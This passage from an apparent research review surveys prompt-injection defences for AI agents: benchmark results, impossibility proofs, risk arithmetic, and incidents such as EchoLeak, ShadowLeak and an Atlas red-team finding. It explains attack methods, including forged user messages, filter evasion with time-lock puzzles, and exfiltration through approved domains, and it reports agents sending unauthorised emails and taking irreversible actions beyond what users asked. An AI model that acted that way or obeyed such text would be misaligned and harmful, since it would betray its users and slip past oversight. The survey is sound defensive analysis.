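CaMeL completes none of the tasks because it fixes its program in advance. Progent fails because the model that writes its rules makes more mistakes when there are more tools to choose from. Over a long task, these mistakes add up until the rules block almost every useful tool. On AgentDojo, Progent was among the defences that reduced task completion the least.

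PromptGuard 2's clean utility is the most misleading guide to its utility under attack. The setup discards any flagged tool result entirely, as in the PIPETTE experiments, so the agent finishes 60.0% of tasks without an attack but only 20.8% under attack. When Ma and colleagues ran PromptGuard on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, they deleted only the flagged sentences, and utility fell much less, from 41.7% to 37.3% under the same kind of attack. Neither setup stopped many attacks.

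Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injections, did best on balance among the defences Li and colleagues tested. It finished 53.4% of tasks under attack, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. But these injections were static, and a search-based attack had earlier succeeded against the same model in 96% of AgentDojo cases.

ROPE is newer than this comparison. In the AutoDojo tests on AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini with ROPE finished 43.3% of tasks when there was no attack, close to the 46.7% it finished without a defence, and only 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded. No other defence in the test that kept attack success low came near this completion rate. But AgentDyn also shares authors with ROPE, so this test isn't independent either. The results were worse on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the agent finished 12.3% of tasks under attack, compared with 30.2% without a defence, though only 0.7% of adaptive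 attacks succeeded.

### Stopping to ask

If the document doesn't make clear what to do, the agent can ask the user. Li and colleagues told their agents not to ask, because pausing to do so lowered the agents' scores.

Asking the user for missing information also carries a security risk. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) also started with AgentDojo tasks and removed from each one detail that only the user could supply, such as a recipient or a date. The agent then had to ask for it through a special tool. In the attacked runs, the reply contained both the missing detail and an injection. The researchers compared these runs with the ordinary case, where the request is complete and the injection arrives in a tool result.

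| Model | Injection in a tool result | Injection in the reply to a question |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both conditions. When the attack worked on other models, the agent often also finished the user's task.

The test assumes that an outsider can get text into the channel that carries the user's reply. An outsider might manage this if the user pastes the answer from a forwarded email, but not if the user types it directly. To see whether asking was the problem, Sehwag and colleagues also placed the injection in an ordinary tool result after the agent had asked its question. Attack success rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points on the Gemini models and fell on DeepSeek V3.2 and the Qwen models. So most of the danger comes from injections in the reply,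 which the models treat as trusted because they requested it and it seems to come from the user.

Two added defences helped only partly. On Gemini 3 Flash, a filter that scanned replies lowered the attack success rate from 35.7% to 27.0%, and a restriction on which tools the agent could use next lowered it to 23.9%. The attacks weren't adaptive. Each task also involved only one missing detail and one question, and Sehwag and colleagues expect longer conversations to be more vulnerable. An operator who wants agents to check payments with the user therefore needs a confirmation channel that only the user can write to.

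### An attacker who only wants the task to fail

The attackers in these benchmarks want the agent to do something for them, but others may just want the user's task to go wrong. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) separates task-preserving attackers from task-disrupting ones. If the agent is sending a report to the user's supervisor, a task-preserving attacker might have it sent to themselves as well, while a task-disrupting attacker might stop the supervisor from getting it. Disruption includes wrong results too, such as a summary that gives the total of a $500 invoice as $50. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) also lists blocking normal operation and ending a task early among attackers' goals.

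If a defence halts or discards data on suspicion, like defence Y in the invented table, this attacker can use it to stop the user's task. An old, well-known injection is more useful for this than a subtle new one, because it is more likely to set off the filter. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related attack on chat services, in which planted text makes the safeguard reject harmless requests.

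AutoDojo's detailed results show the effect, even though the attacks in that test weren't meant to stop the user's task. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash with Protect AI's detector, the agent finished 51.4% of tasks under adaptive injections but only 31.9% under static ones. Yet the static attack was weaker by the usual measure, with a success rate of 4.6% compared with 7.2% for the adaptive attack. With both PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, the agent finished fewer tasks under static injections than under adaptive ones on all five models. In the bill example, PIGuard blocked the static injection but left the agent with only a harmless fragment of the file, which didn't include the bill it was meant to pay.

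When a defence uses a language model to review each action, an attacker can also stall the agent by making the review very long, because the agent can't proceed until the reviewer reaches a verdict. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text that led reviewers to produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. In complete agent systems, the delay grew up to 18-fold for an agent operating a desktop and up to 148-fold for a group of cooperating agents. If several agents share a reviewer, one document containing such text can delay them all.

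A time limit doesn't solve the problem of planted text that keeps the reviewer deliberating. If the action goes ahead when time runs out, the attacker has got past the reviewer, and if the software blocks it, the user's task fails. Zhou and colleagues found that filters placed in front of the reviewer missed the planted text, and that more capable reviewers could take even longer. Checks made by ordinary software don't have this weakness, because text can't make them deliberate.

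*SecInfer* (2025) points out that an agent under attack can finish the task only if the contaminated data still contains the information it needs. If the task is to pay a bill, for example, an attacker who controls the bill can delete the account number, and no defence can restore it.

### Removing the injection and carrying on

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines a defence as having failed if it detects the injection but doesn't finish the user's task. Several recent defences try to meet this standard by cleaning the data instead of discarding it.

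*CausalArmor* (2026) acts when the agent proposes a suspicious tool call. A language model rewrites the passages that seem to have caused the call, using the user's request and the tool's description to help it delete the injection and keep the facts. The defence then hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the injection, because the agent might otherwise repeat the attacker's command from that reasoning. Finally, the agent plans again from the cleaned data.

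*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a model which cleans tool results can match CaMeL's attack success rate with much higher utility. That result comes from existing benchmarks, and tests of DataFilter show why it may not hold when attacks adapt. Against the static attack on GPT-4o-mini, DataFilter cut attack success from 58.6% to 12.6% and raised utility under attack from 42.4% to 53.2%. After six rounds of adaptation, attacks succeeded 33.4% of the time and utility under attack fell to 45.8%. Cleaning tool results preserves far more of the user's task than discarding them does, but it still depends on a model that can recognise the injection.

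### Have stronger models reduced the cost?

A better model can't use data that a filter has deleted or a tool that a policy has blocked. In the AutoDojo tests, the five main models had a clean utility between 63% and 90% without PIGuard, and between 33% and 47% with it. The strongest therefore lost the most, with clean utility falling 44 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash compared with 23 for GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues also tested PIGuard on the larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, where clean utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4% and the adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

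AgentDyn also shows that a defence can hold a stronger model to about the same low completion rate as a weaker one. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 71.7% of its tasks and GPT-4o finished 53.3%. With PIGuard, they finished 13.3% and 10.0%, and with CaMeL neither finished any. Li and colleagues found a similar drop for GPT-5.1, from 61.7% without a defence to 11.7% with PIGuard.

Stronger models have instead reduced the benefit of these defences. On Claude Haiku 4.5, AutoDojo's attacker succeeded only 1.8% of the time with no defence installed, so a perfect defence could have prevented only seven attacks in 389 cases. CaMeL prevented five of them but lowered clean utility by 30 points. The attacker had only six rounds, though. Newer models have failed far more often against longer searches, and against such an attacker CaMeL would prevent more attacks for the same 30-point loss.

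## Do impossibility arguments rule out a reliable defence?

Every defence so far either lets some attacks through or stops the agent from finishing some of the user's tasks. Researchers may simply not have found a reliable defence yet, but some argue that none is possible. Their arguments draw on the design of language models, on a theory of privacy, on topology and on cryptography, and they rule out different things.

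### No boundary inside the model

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect a fix for prompt injection like the parameterised query, which made SQL injection rare. In a parameterised query, the programmer sends the database a command with an empty slot, such as "find the user named ___", and sends the visitor's text separately. The database uses that text only to fill the slot, so even text that looks like a command can't become one.

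The argument runs as follows:

1. Parameterised queries work because a database handles instructions and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation.
2. A language model handles all text in the same way, by predicting the next token from everything before it.
3. Detectors, markers and training try to add the distinction on top of this process, which doesn't itself make it.
4. Prompt injection may therefore never be preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

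The premises fit StruQ, which copied the SQL fix but still relied on training to make the model respect its separators. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that developers can limit the harm it does but can't eliminate the confusion.

The impossibility arguments concern the model, but an agent also includes ordinary software. CaMeL comes close to a parameterised query, because the bill can only fill slots in a program that already exists. Dongol's proof of relative security holds even for a model that obeys injections, because the guarantee comes from removing tools. David C also recommends safeguards of this kind.

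The SQL comparison also shows that even a perfect fix would not stop every attack. A parameterised query stops a visitor from adding a command, but if the visitor types a false account number into a payment form, the database will still store it. An equally good fix for agents would stop attack A, the added instruction, but not attack B, the altered account number.

### An attempt to prove it

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the architectural argument into a theorem. They define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. If two untrusted texts u and u′ have the same meaning, the model must make the same control decisions after reading either one:

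if u ≡ u′, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

Here s stands for the trusted instructions, and C gives the probability of each control decision, such as whether to refuse or to authorise a tool call. Rewording a bill or changing its encoding shouldn't affect whether the agent pays it.

The proof begins with the model's internal representations, the vectors into which it converts text. Suppose an observer sees one of these vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

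½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. If TV is 0.9, for example, even the best observer is wrong 5% of the time. At the model's input, a word such as "the" has the same vector whoever wrote it, so some error is unavoidable. Pant and colleagues then point out that untrusted text feeds into the model's decisions, since otherwise the model couldn't use it. Finally, a text can be reworded in endless ways, and developers can train on only finitely many of them. Correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

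This last step shows that finite training can't guarantee the property. The paper goes on to conclude that the property fails, but the step doesn't show that some wording must break it. A child who has practised a few hundred additions may add every pair of numbers correctly, even though the practice didn't guarantee it.

The proof must also assume that the distributions still overlap deep inside the model, where each vector reflects the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues offer measurements on Llama 3.1 8B as evidence, but their measure of distance can be small even for distributions that don't overlap at all, so the measurements can't confirm the assumption.

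The property also differs from security. A model that obeys every injection, however the attacker words it, satisfies the equation. Refusing a harmless request only when it arrives in an unusual encoding violates the equation, but this doesn't help an attacker. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models, both models refused every harmful request. The injections changed only the length and tone of the replies, which the researchers accept is not a strict violation.

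They exempt systems that process trusted and untrusted text with separate encoders, use an architecture that restricts what untrusted text can influence, or have outside software authorise tool calls. They also cite ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different vectors from the first layer onwards. An attacker can't forge that difference, but whether the model acts on it still depends on training, as with StruQ's separators.

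### When the question is whether a claim is true

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent has to decide whether the approval is real. If it ignores all such statements, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

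Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse this with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. According to the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For instance, a laboratory may send a patient's test results to the patient's doctor, but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each flow, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from disclosures to anything an agent might do.

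| Parameter | Meaning for an agent | In the bill task |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | The user |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | Whoever holds the account on the bill |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The user, whose money it is |
| Information type | What action or data the request involves | A payment of the amount on the bill |
| Transmission principle | What authorises the action | The user's instruction to pay this bill |

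An attack gives one of these parameters a false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true. Attack B falsifies the receiver by making the thief's account appear to be the creditor's. An injection that poses as a message from the user falsifies the sender.

The argument is then:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about its context.
2. An agent learns some of these facts only from text that an attacker could have written, and it can't check them.
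3. An attacker can write exactly what an honest person would write if the facts were true.
4. A policy that acts on such text will therefore carry out some attacks, and a policy that doesn't will block some legitimate actions.

An attacker can also manipulate the agent's judgment without changing the parameters. For example, the attacker might ask the agent by email to confirm a meeting, claiming that an important client has been waiting since Monday. If the claim is true, confirming the meeting serves the user, but the agent may have no way to check.

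### The proof behind the trade-off

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a formal version in an appendix. Let w be the true state of the world. The agent has certain ways to verify claims and a limited budget for using them. Its observation O(w) is everything available to it when it decides, including verified facts and unverified claims. A policy sets the probability p that the agent acts, given each observation.

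Now take two states. In w⁺ the action is appropriate. In w⁻ it is not, but an attacker has produced the same observation without contradicting anything the agent verified. Because O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), the policy must act with the same probability in both, so

P(acts in w⁻) + P(blocks in w⁺) = p + (1 − p) = 1

Suppose the bill shows a new account number. In w⁺ the company has changed banks and the account is its own. In w⁻ a thief has put the same number on the bill and the account is the thief's. The agent sees the same file in both cases, so if it pays 90% of the time, it pays the thief 90% of the time in w⁻ and fails to pay the company 10% of the time in w⁺. These two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

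The proof makes no assumption about language models, so it applies equally to a human clerk who sees the same file and makes the same checks. It is very short because it doesn't settle the difficult question, which is whether such a pair of states exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and say that a trusted verifier could tell the two states apart. The "always" in their title rests on a further, informal argument that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts and that each means of verification covers only some of them.

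The theorem also doesn't account for how often the honest state occurs. Honest bills almost never require the agent to send out private data, so an agent loses almost nothing by refusing to send it in attack A. Refusing unfamiliar account numbers in attack B does much more harm, because the agent would also reject every honest first bill from a new supplier.

### Emails that claim permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails to test whether current defences can cope with false context. The emails in each pair differ in one clause, which either claims that the user's assistant already has permission to reply or says only that an automated reply would be fine.

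They ran two of Meta's injection filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a filter scores a random email with the false claim higher than a random neutral one. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The dataset makes this result less surprising. The instructions for generating it required both versions to use similar vocabulary and asked for claims that would fool a careful human reader. The filters also saw only the email, and nothing in the email shows whether the user really gave permission. The test is good evidence that a filter can't supply missing facts, but it doesn't measure how well filters catch ordinary injections.

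The same problem appears in material that nobody designed to be ambiguous. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) examines instructions hidden in software documentation, where legitimate installation guides are full of commands, file paths and web addresses. Language models used as filters rarely raised false alarms but missed most of the hidden attacks. According to the paper, stricter filtering would flag more of the legitimate guides.

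Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave the emails to two assistants that could send replies. One ran on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on Meta SecAlign, the version of that model trained to resist injections. When the user had only asked for something like a summary, the assistant was supposed to send nothing.

| Model | Sends after a neutral email | Sends after a false claim of permission |
|---|---|---|
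| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% |

The resistant model did much worse, but the false claim raised the rate by only three or four percentage points on either model. Both models failed mostly by going beyond the limits of the user's request. The operator's instructions may have contributed, because they allowed the assistant to send mail whenever this seemed appropriate and told it not to ask first. The result shows that training against injected commands doesn't teach a model what the user has authorised, and may make it worse at judging this.

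In another test, the user asked for a summary of emails and a warning about anything suspicious in them. The emails contained injections from a public contest. Neither model sent anything, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections, while Meta SecAlign flagged only 54.6%. A model that has learned to ignore injections may also fail to report them.

### An attacker who adjusts the context

One adaptive attack targeted an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another copy of the same model wrote the attack emails. This attacker was given the assistant's standing instructions and feedback from a judging model on which of its claims the assistant had accepted as true. It could run three independent searches of up to 15 emails for each of 150 scenarios.

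The attack got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The first attempt worked in 61.4% of cases. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as the user's instruction. The best emails, unchanged, also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models might resist better, though they would receive the same forged messages.

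The success rate is high partly because the assistant had no way to check the claim. Ordinary software could have searched the user's sent mail and found no such message. Attempts to persuade the assistant without forging anything were much less successful. They rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their success rate reached 79.0% on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model had sometimes broken the rules by inventing the user's consent.

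Two further experiments had no attacker, and in both the agents made fewer mistakes when they had more information. In one, a user delegated a limited set of jobs and someone then asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time, or 7.0% if it had first seen examples of normal requests. For GPT-5.4 the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. In the other, a colleague's email mixed an authorised internal job with an unauthorised reply to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the reply in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2. Users could therefore prevent much of the ambiguity that looks unavoidable by giving the agent more information.

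### The defence trilemma

A different kind of argument concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity.** Similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation.** The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- **Completeness.** After rewriting, every prompt is safe.

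In the formal statement, X is the space of prompts and f(x) is a score for how harmful the model's response to prompt x would be. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts score below τ and others above it, and that X is a connected Hausdorff space. "Connected" means that the space is in one piece, and "Hausdorff" means that any two different points can be enclosed in open regions that don't overlap. Under these assumptions, no continuous function D from X to X both leaves every safe prompt unchanged (D(x) = x) and turns every prompt into a safe one (f(D(x)) < τ).

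For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. Since the wrapper is continuous and its outputs for these prompts approach 0.5, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper has let through a prompt it should have changed.

The general proof works the same way. The points that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged form a closed set, which means the set includes any point its members approach. The safe region is not closed, because in a connected space it always has edge points outside it. The wrapper must therefore leave at least one of these edge points unchanged, and the score there is exactly τ.

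### Does the trilemma apply to text?

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, so the mathematics is probably right. But the proofs assume that the space of prompts is connected, and it is not, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens and nothing lies between one sequence and the next. In one of the paper's own counterexamples, the space has just two prompts and a wrapper can have all three properties.

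They reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of observed scores, and that the theorem then applies to that surface. That is true, but the edge point may fall between real prompts, in which case an attacker can't type it. Models convert tokens into vectors in a continuous space, but someone who writes an email can produce only the vectors of actual tokens.

They also prove a version for finite sets that doesn't assume continuity. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe must give at least two different prompts the same output. This is hardly a limitation, since a wrapper that turns an infected bill into the clean bill gives both bills the same output. Bhatt and colleagues accept that such a defence works this way, and point out that anyone who wants a record of attacks must make it before the rewriting.

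Many real filters aren't continuous either. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a classifier that reports an injection if a model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". A tiny change in the text can flip the answer. In the example with numbers, a wrapper can make every prompt safe with the same kind of jump, by leaving everything below 0.5 alone and sending everything else to 0. But a classifier that avoids the theorem isn't necessarily secure. An injection can also target the Gemini classifier, because it reads the untrusted text itself.

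A further result seems more worrying. If the harm score rises steeply enough at the edge of the safe region, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, not just a point. Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a grid of prompt styles, 66 of which were unsafe. Their main check used a "defence" that changed nothing, so all 66 were bound to stay unsafe. A second simulated wrapper moved the prompts, but almost parallel to the edge of the safe region. The theorem predicted that three styles would stay unsafe. Those three did, and 65 others were also unsafe. A simulated wrapper that could jump up to eight grid steps left none unsafe.

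The theorem also assumes that harm depends only on the prompt. But in attack B, the same file is harmless if the account belongs to the company and harmful if it belongs to a thief, so no score calculated from the text can be right in both cases.

Bhatt and colleagues say their result does not cover training, changes to the model's architecture, discontinuous defences, output filters, human review or any defence that gives up some utility. Nearly every defence that researchers have tested on agents belongs to one of these groups.

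### Can a filter keep up with the model?

Older results concern how hard it is to filter outputs. *LLM Censorship* (2023) shows that deciding whether an output has a forbidden meaning can be undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. It also describes attackers who obtain several permitted outputs and combine them into a forbidden one. Undecidability rules out a filter that blocks every forbidden output and allows every permitted one, but a filter can still block whatever it can't classify, although it will then also block some permitted text.

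In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that have less time to compute than the model they protect. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle is to find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. This can be done by starting with r and squaring t times, and cryptographers believe there is no faster way without knowing the primes.

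Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. For example, if n = 33 = 3 × 11, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring r ten times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time gives 16. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 steps, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the shortcut still takes moments, while solving the puzzle without it takes as long as its creator wants.

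In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The encrypted text looks random, so the attacker can hide it in the apparently random word choices of an innocent prompt. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. The model does have time to solve it, and then decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

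The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internals while it runs, and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message in. Most importantly, it assumes a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model could exist, but not that any current model behaves this way. They admit that their example may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have sometimes become real, as in 2016, when an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical.

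They prove a similar result for filters that check a model's output, but only where it is hard to tell whether the output is harmful. Where this is easy, they note, the filter is trivial to build. Many rules for tool calls are easy to check. For example, checking whether a payee is on an approved list takes a fraction of a second, and an attacker can't make it take longer by putting a puzzle in the bill.

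False alarms are a more immediate limit on practical filters. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that detectors need an extremely low false-alarm rate, which many don't achieve. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains an injection and a filter wrongly flags 1% of honest documents. Even if it catches every attack, it will flag about ten honest documents for each malicious one.

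### Checking facts and narrowing the task

The most direct reply to the contextual integrity argument is to give the agent better evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest using cryptography to prove who sent a message, asking the user questions, and checking claims against outside records, but argue that an attacker can always invent a claim that none of these covers.

But an operator only has to verify the claims that the agent may act on, not every claim an attacker might invent. If the agent can pay only accounts on an approved list, no story about an urgent client or an approving manager, true or false, can change who gets paid. The user loses some flexibility as a result. Attackers will also ask someone to add a new account to the list. That request needs a check too, such as a call to a phone number the company already had on file, but it arises far less often than a bill.

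Narrowing the task has a similar effect. An agent that only pays regular suppliers rarely needs to do anything unusual, so its operator can block unusual actions with little disruption to legitimate work. An agent that handles everything in an inbox meets many more cases in which legitimate and malicious requests look the same.

### Is a small risk good enough?

Most of these arguments rule out only a perfect defence. A cipher also fails if an attacker guesses the key, but people still rely on it because the chance is so small. Neither the architectural argument nor the trilemma rules out a defence that reduces successful attacks to one in a million. But they don't show how anyone could know the rate is that low when an attacker can choose the input.

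The contextual integrity theorem is stricter because it quantifies the trade-off between refusing thieves and paying honest companies. If the agent pays thieves only 1% of the time when their files look the same as an honest company's, it also turns away 99% of the honest companies in that position. The share of tasks it loses overall depends on how many honest bills are ambiguous. If 2% of honest bills can't be checked against anything, an agent that refuses all such bills loses at most 2% of its tasks and never pays a thief on one of them. If it asks the user instead, it may lose fewer.

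People face the same ambiguity, and businesses still pay their bills, so an agent can be useful without being perfect. But this doesn't show that an agent is as safe as a clerk. An attacker can rehearse against a private copy of an agent, and a trick that fools one copy may fool thousands of others on the same day. A suspicious clerk can also phone someone to check, whereas an agent can make only the checks its operator has provided.

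### Which guarantees are left

| Argument | Guarantee it counts against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No boundary inside the model | Training or markers alone make a model treat all untrusted text as data | Limits enforced by outside software, or a low but non-zero failure rate |
| Contextual integrity | The agent completes every legitimate task and carries out no attack, even when it can't tell the two apart | Both, where the agent can check the facts that distinguish them |
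| Defence trilemma | A continuous wrapper makes every prompt safe without changing safe ones | Almost every defence in use |
| Limits of filtering | A fast filter catches every harmful prompt, whatever model it protects | Filters for particular models, and simple rules for tool calls |

None of the four arguments rules out a defence against attack A that provably stops untrusted text from adding actions to a plan. For attack B, only the contextual integrity argument matters, and neither a better model nor a better filter overcomes it. Like the proof by Pandey and colleagues, it implies that a defence needs a record the thief can't alter.

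## What risk remains in use, and when is it acceptable?

An operator who lets an agent pay bills has to decide how much theft to tolerate. Besides the attack success rate measured in tests, the operator needs to know how often the agent will encounter an injection and how much harm each successful attack will do.

### From success rate to expected loss

If a hypothetical service's agents complete a million runs a day and one run in 10,000 meets an injection, 100 runs a day are attacked. If 0.2% of those injections succeed, the rate Anthropic measured for single replayed attacks on Claude Opus 5, attackers would succeed in 0.2 runs a day on average, or about 73 a year.

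That is one successful attack in every five million runs. If the average successful attack costs $10,000, the service loses $730,000 a year, or a fifth of a cent per run. Almost any task worth giving to an agent is worth more than that. But changing one assumption changes the result completely, as these invented cases show.

| Situation | Runs that meet an injection | Injections that succeed | Cost of one success | Expected loss per run |
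|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray injections | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | $10,000 | $0.002 |
| An attacker targets this agent | All | 0.2% | $10,000 | $20 |
| One action can do enormous damage | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | $50 million | $10 |

In the second case the attacker emails forged invoices straight to the agent and can keep trying, so it doesn't help that injections are rare elsewhere. With 15 attempts the success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0%, so an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 50 similar companies might expect to succeed against one of them.

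In the third case, the average is a poor guide. A company can budget for 73 mistaken refunds a year and recover some of the money, but an expected loss of $10 per run is little reassurance if one successful attack could bankrupt it. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made a similar point about test scores in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff reported that attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The file theft succeeded less often than most of the others, but they argued that its consequences still made it a serious risk.

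Irreversible actions are dangerous even without an attacker. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they had asked for. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it.

The figure of 73 is also only an average. Agents that share a model can fail together, so years might pass without a successful attack before hundreds succeed in a single day. One successful attack can also do harm more than once. In a letter to NIST in March 2026, Anthropic warned that an agent may save planted text in its long-term memory and act on it in later sessions, long after a filter let the original document through.

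### How often do agents meet injections?

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the least certain in the example. In April 2026 Google published a study of injections on the public web, based on Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2–3 billion pages a month. Google first searched the archive for phrases from known injections, but most matches were research papers and security articles that discuss prompt injection. It then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage belonged on its page, and people reviewed what was left.

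Few of the real injections were attempts at theft. Some were pranks that told an assistant to change its tone, and others promoted a business or asked AI agents to stay away. One tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading, which could stop a user's task without stealing anything. Google found a small number that tried to steal data and several that told the agent to delete the user's files, but they were crude and mostly looked like experiments or pranks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

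Google published no total, so we can't use its study to replace the one in 10,000 with a real value. Google also searched only for known phrases, and attack B, the bill with the altered account number, contains none of them. The archive leaves out most social media and doesn't cover private email, where many bills arrive.

Agents will probably also encounter attacks more often. Anthropic thinks phishing and ransomware still pay most criminals better than attacks on agents, but expects this to change as companies give agents more access. If an operator grants a permission because attacks are rare today, the permission itself may attract attackers.

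### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents, by sending someone an email. The victim didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, describes how the attack got past three defences.

Microsoft's injection filter failed first, by not flagging the email as an attack. Copilot then followed the email's instructions, gathered private data and put it into a web address in its reply. Other software was supposed to remove such links, but it missed one written in a different format. The last defence let the application load images only from a list of approved sites. The attackers used a Microsoft service on that list, which fetched the address for Copilot and so sent them the data.

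Only the filter relied on a model's judgment. The link remover and the approved list were ordinary software, and they failed because their rules didn't cover this route. Dongol's fence theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that displaying a reply never sends a request to the attacker's server. An application that loaded no images automatically would have satisfied that assumption here, whatever the email said.

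Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw before the details became public and said it knew of no attacker who had used it against a customer. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not that anyone lost data.

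The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because some of these attacks leave little trace. ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, used hidden text in an email to make the agent send out data from the user's Gmail account. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might not have recorded it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests.

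### Living with a risk that won't go away

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't make payments from the user's account, so an agent that has read a stranger's bill couldn't make them either. This would stop the theft in both attack A and attack B, but it would also stop the agent from paying legitimate bills, so someone else would have to pay them.

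He also suggests logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right and the early failures may reveal them. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may not be suitable for the job.

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. To find attacks before criminals do, the company uses reinforcement learning to train a model to hijack Atlas's browser agent. The attacking model tests each injection in a simulator, reads the agent's private reasoning and revises the injection. In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

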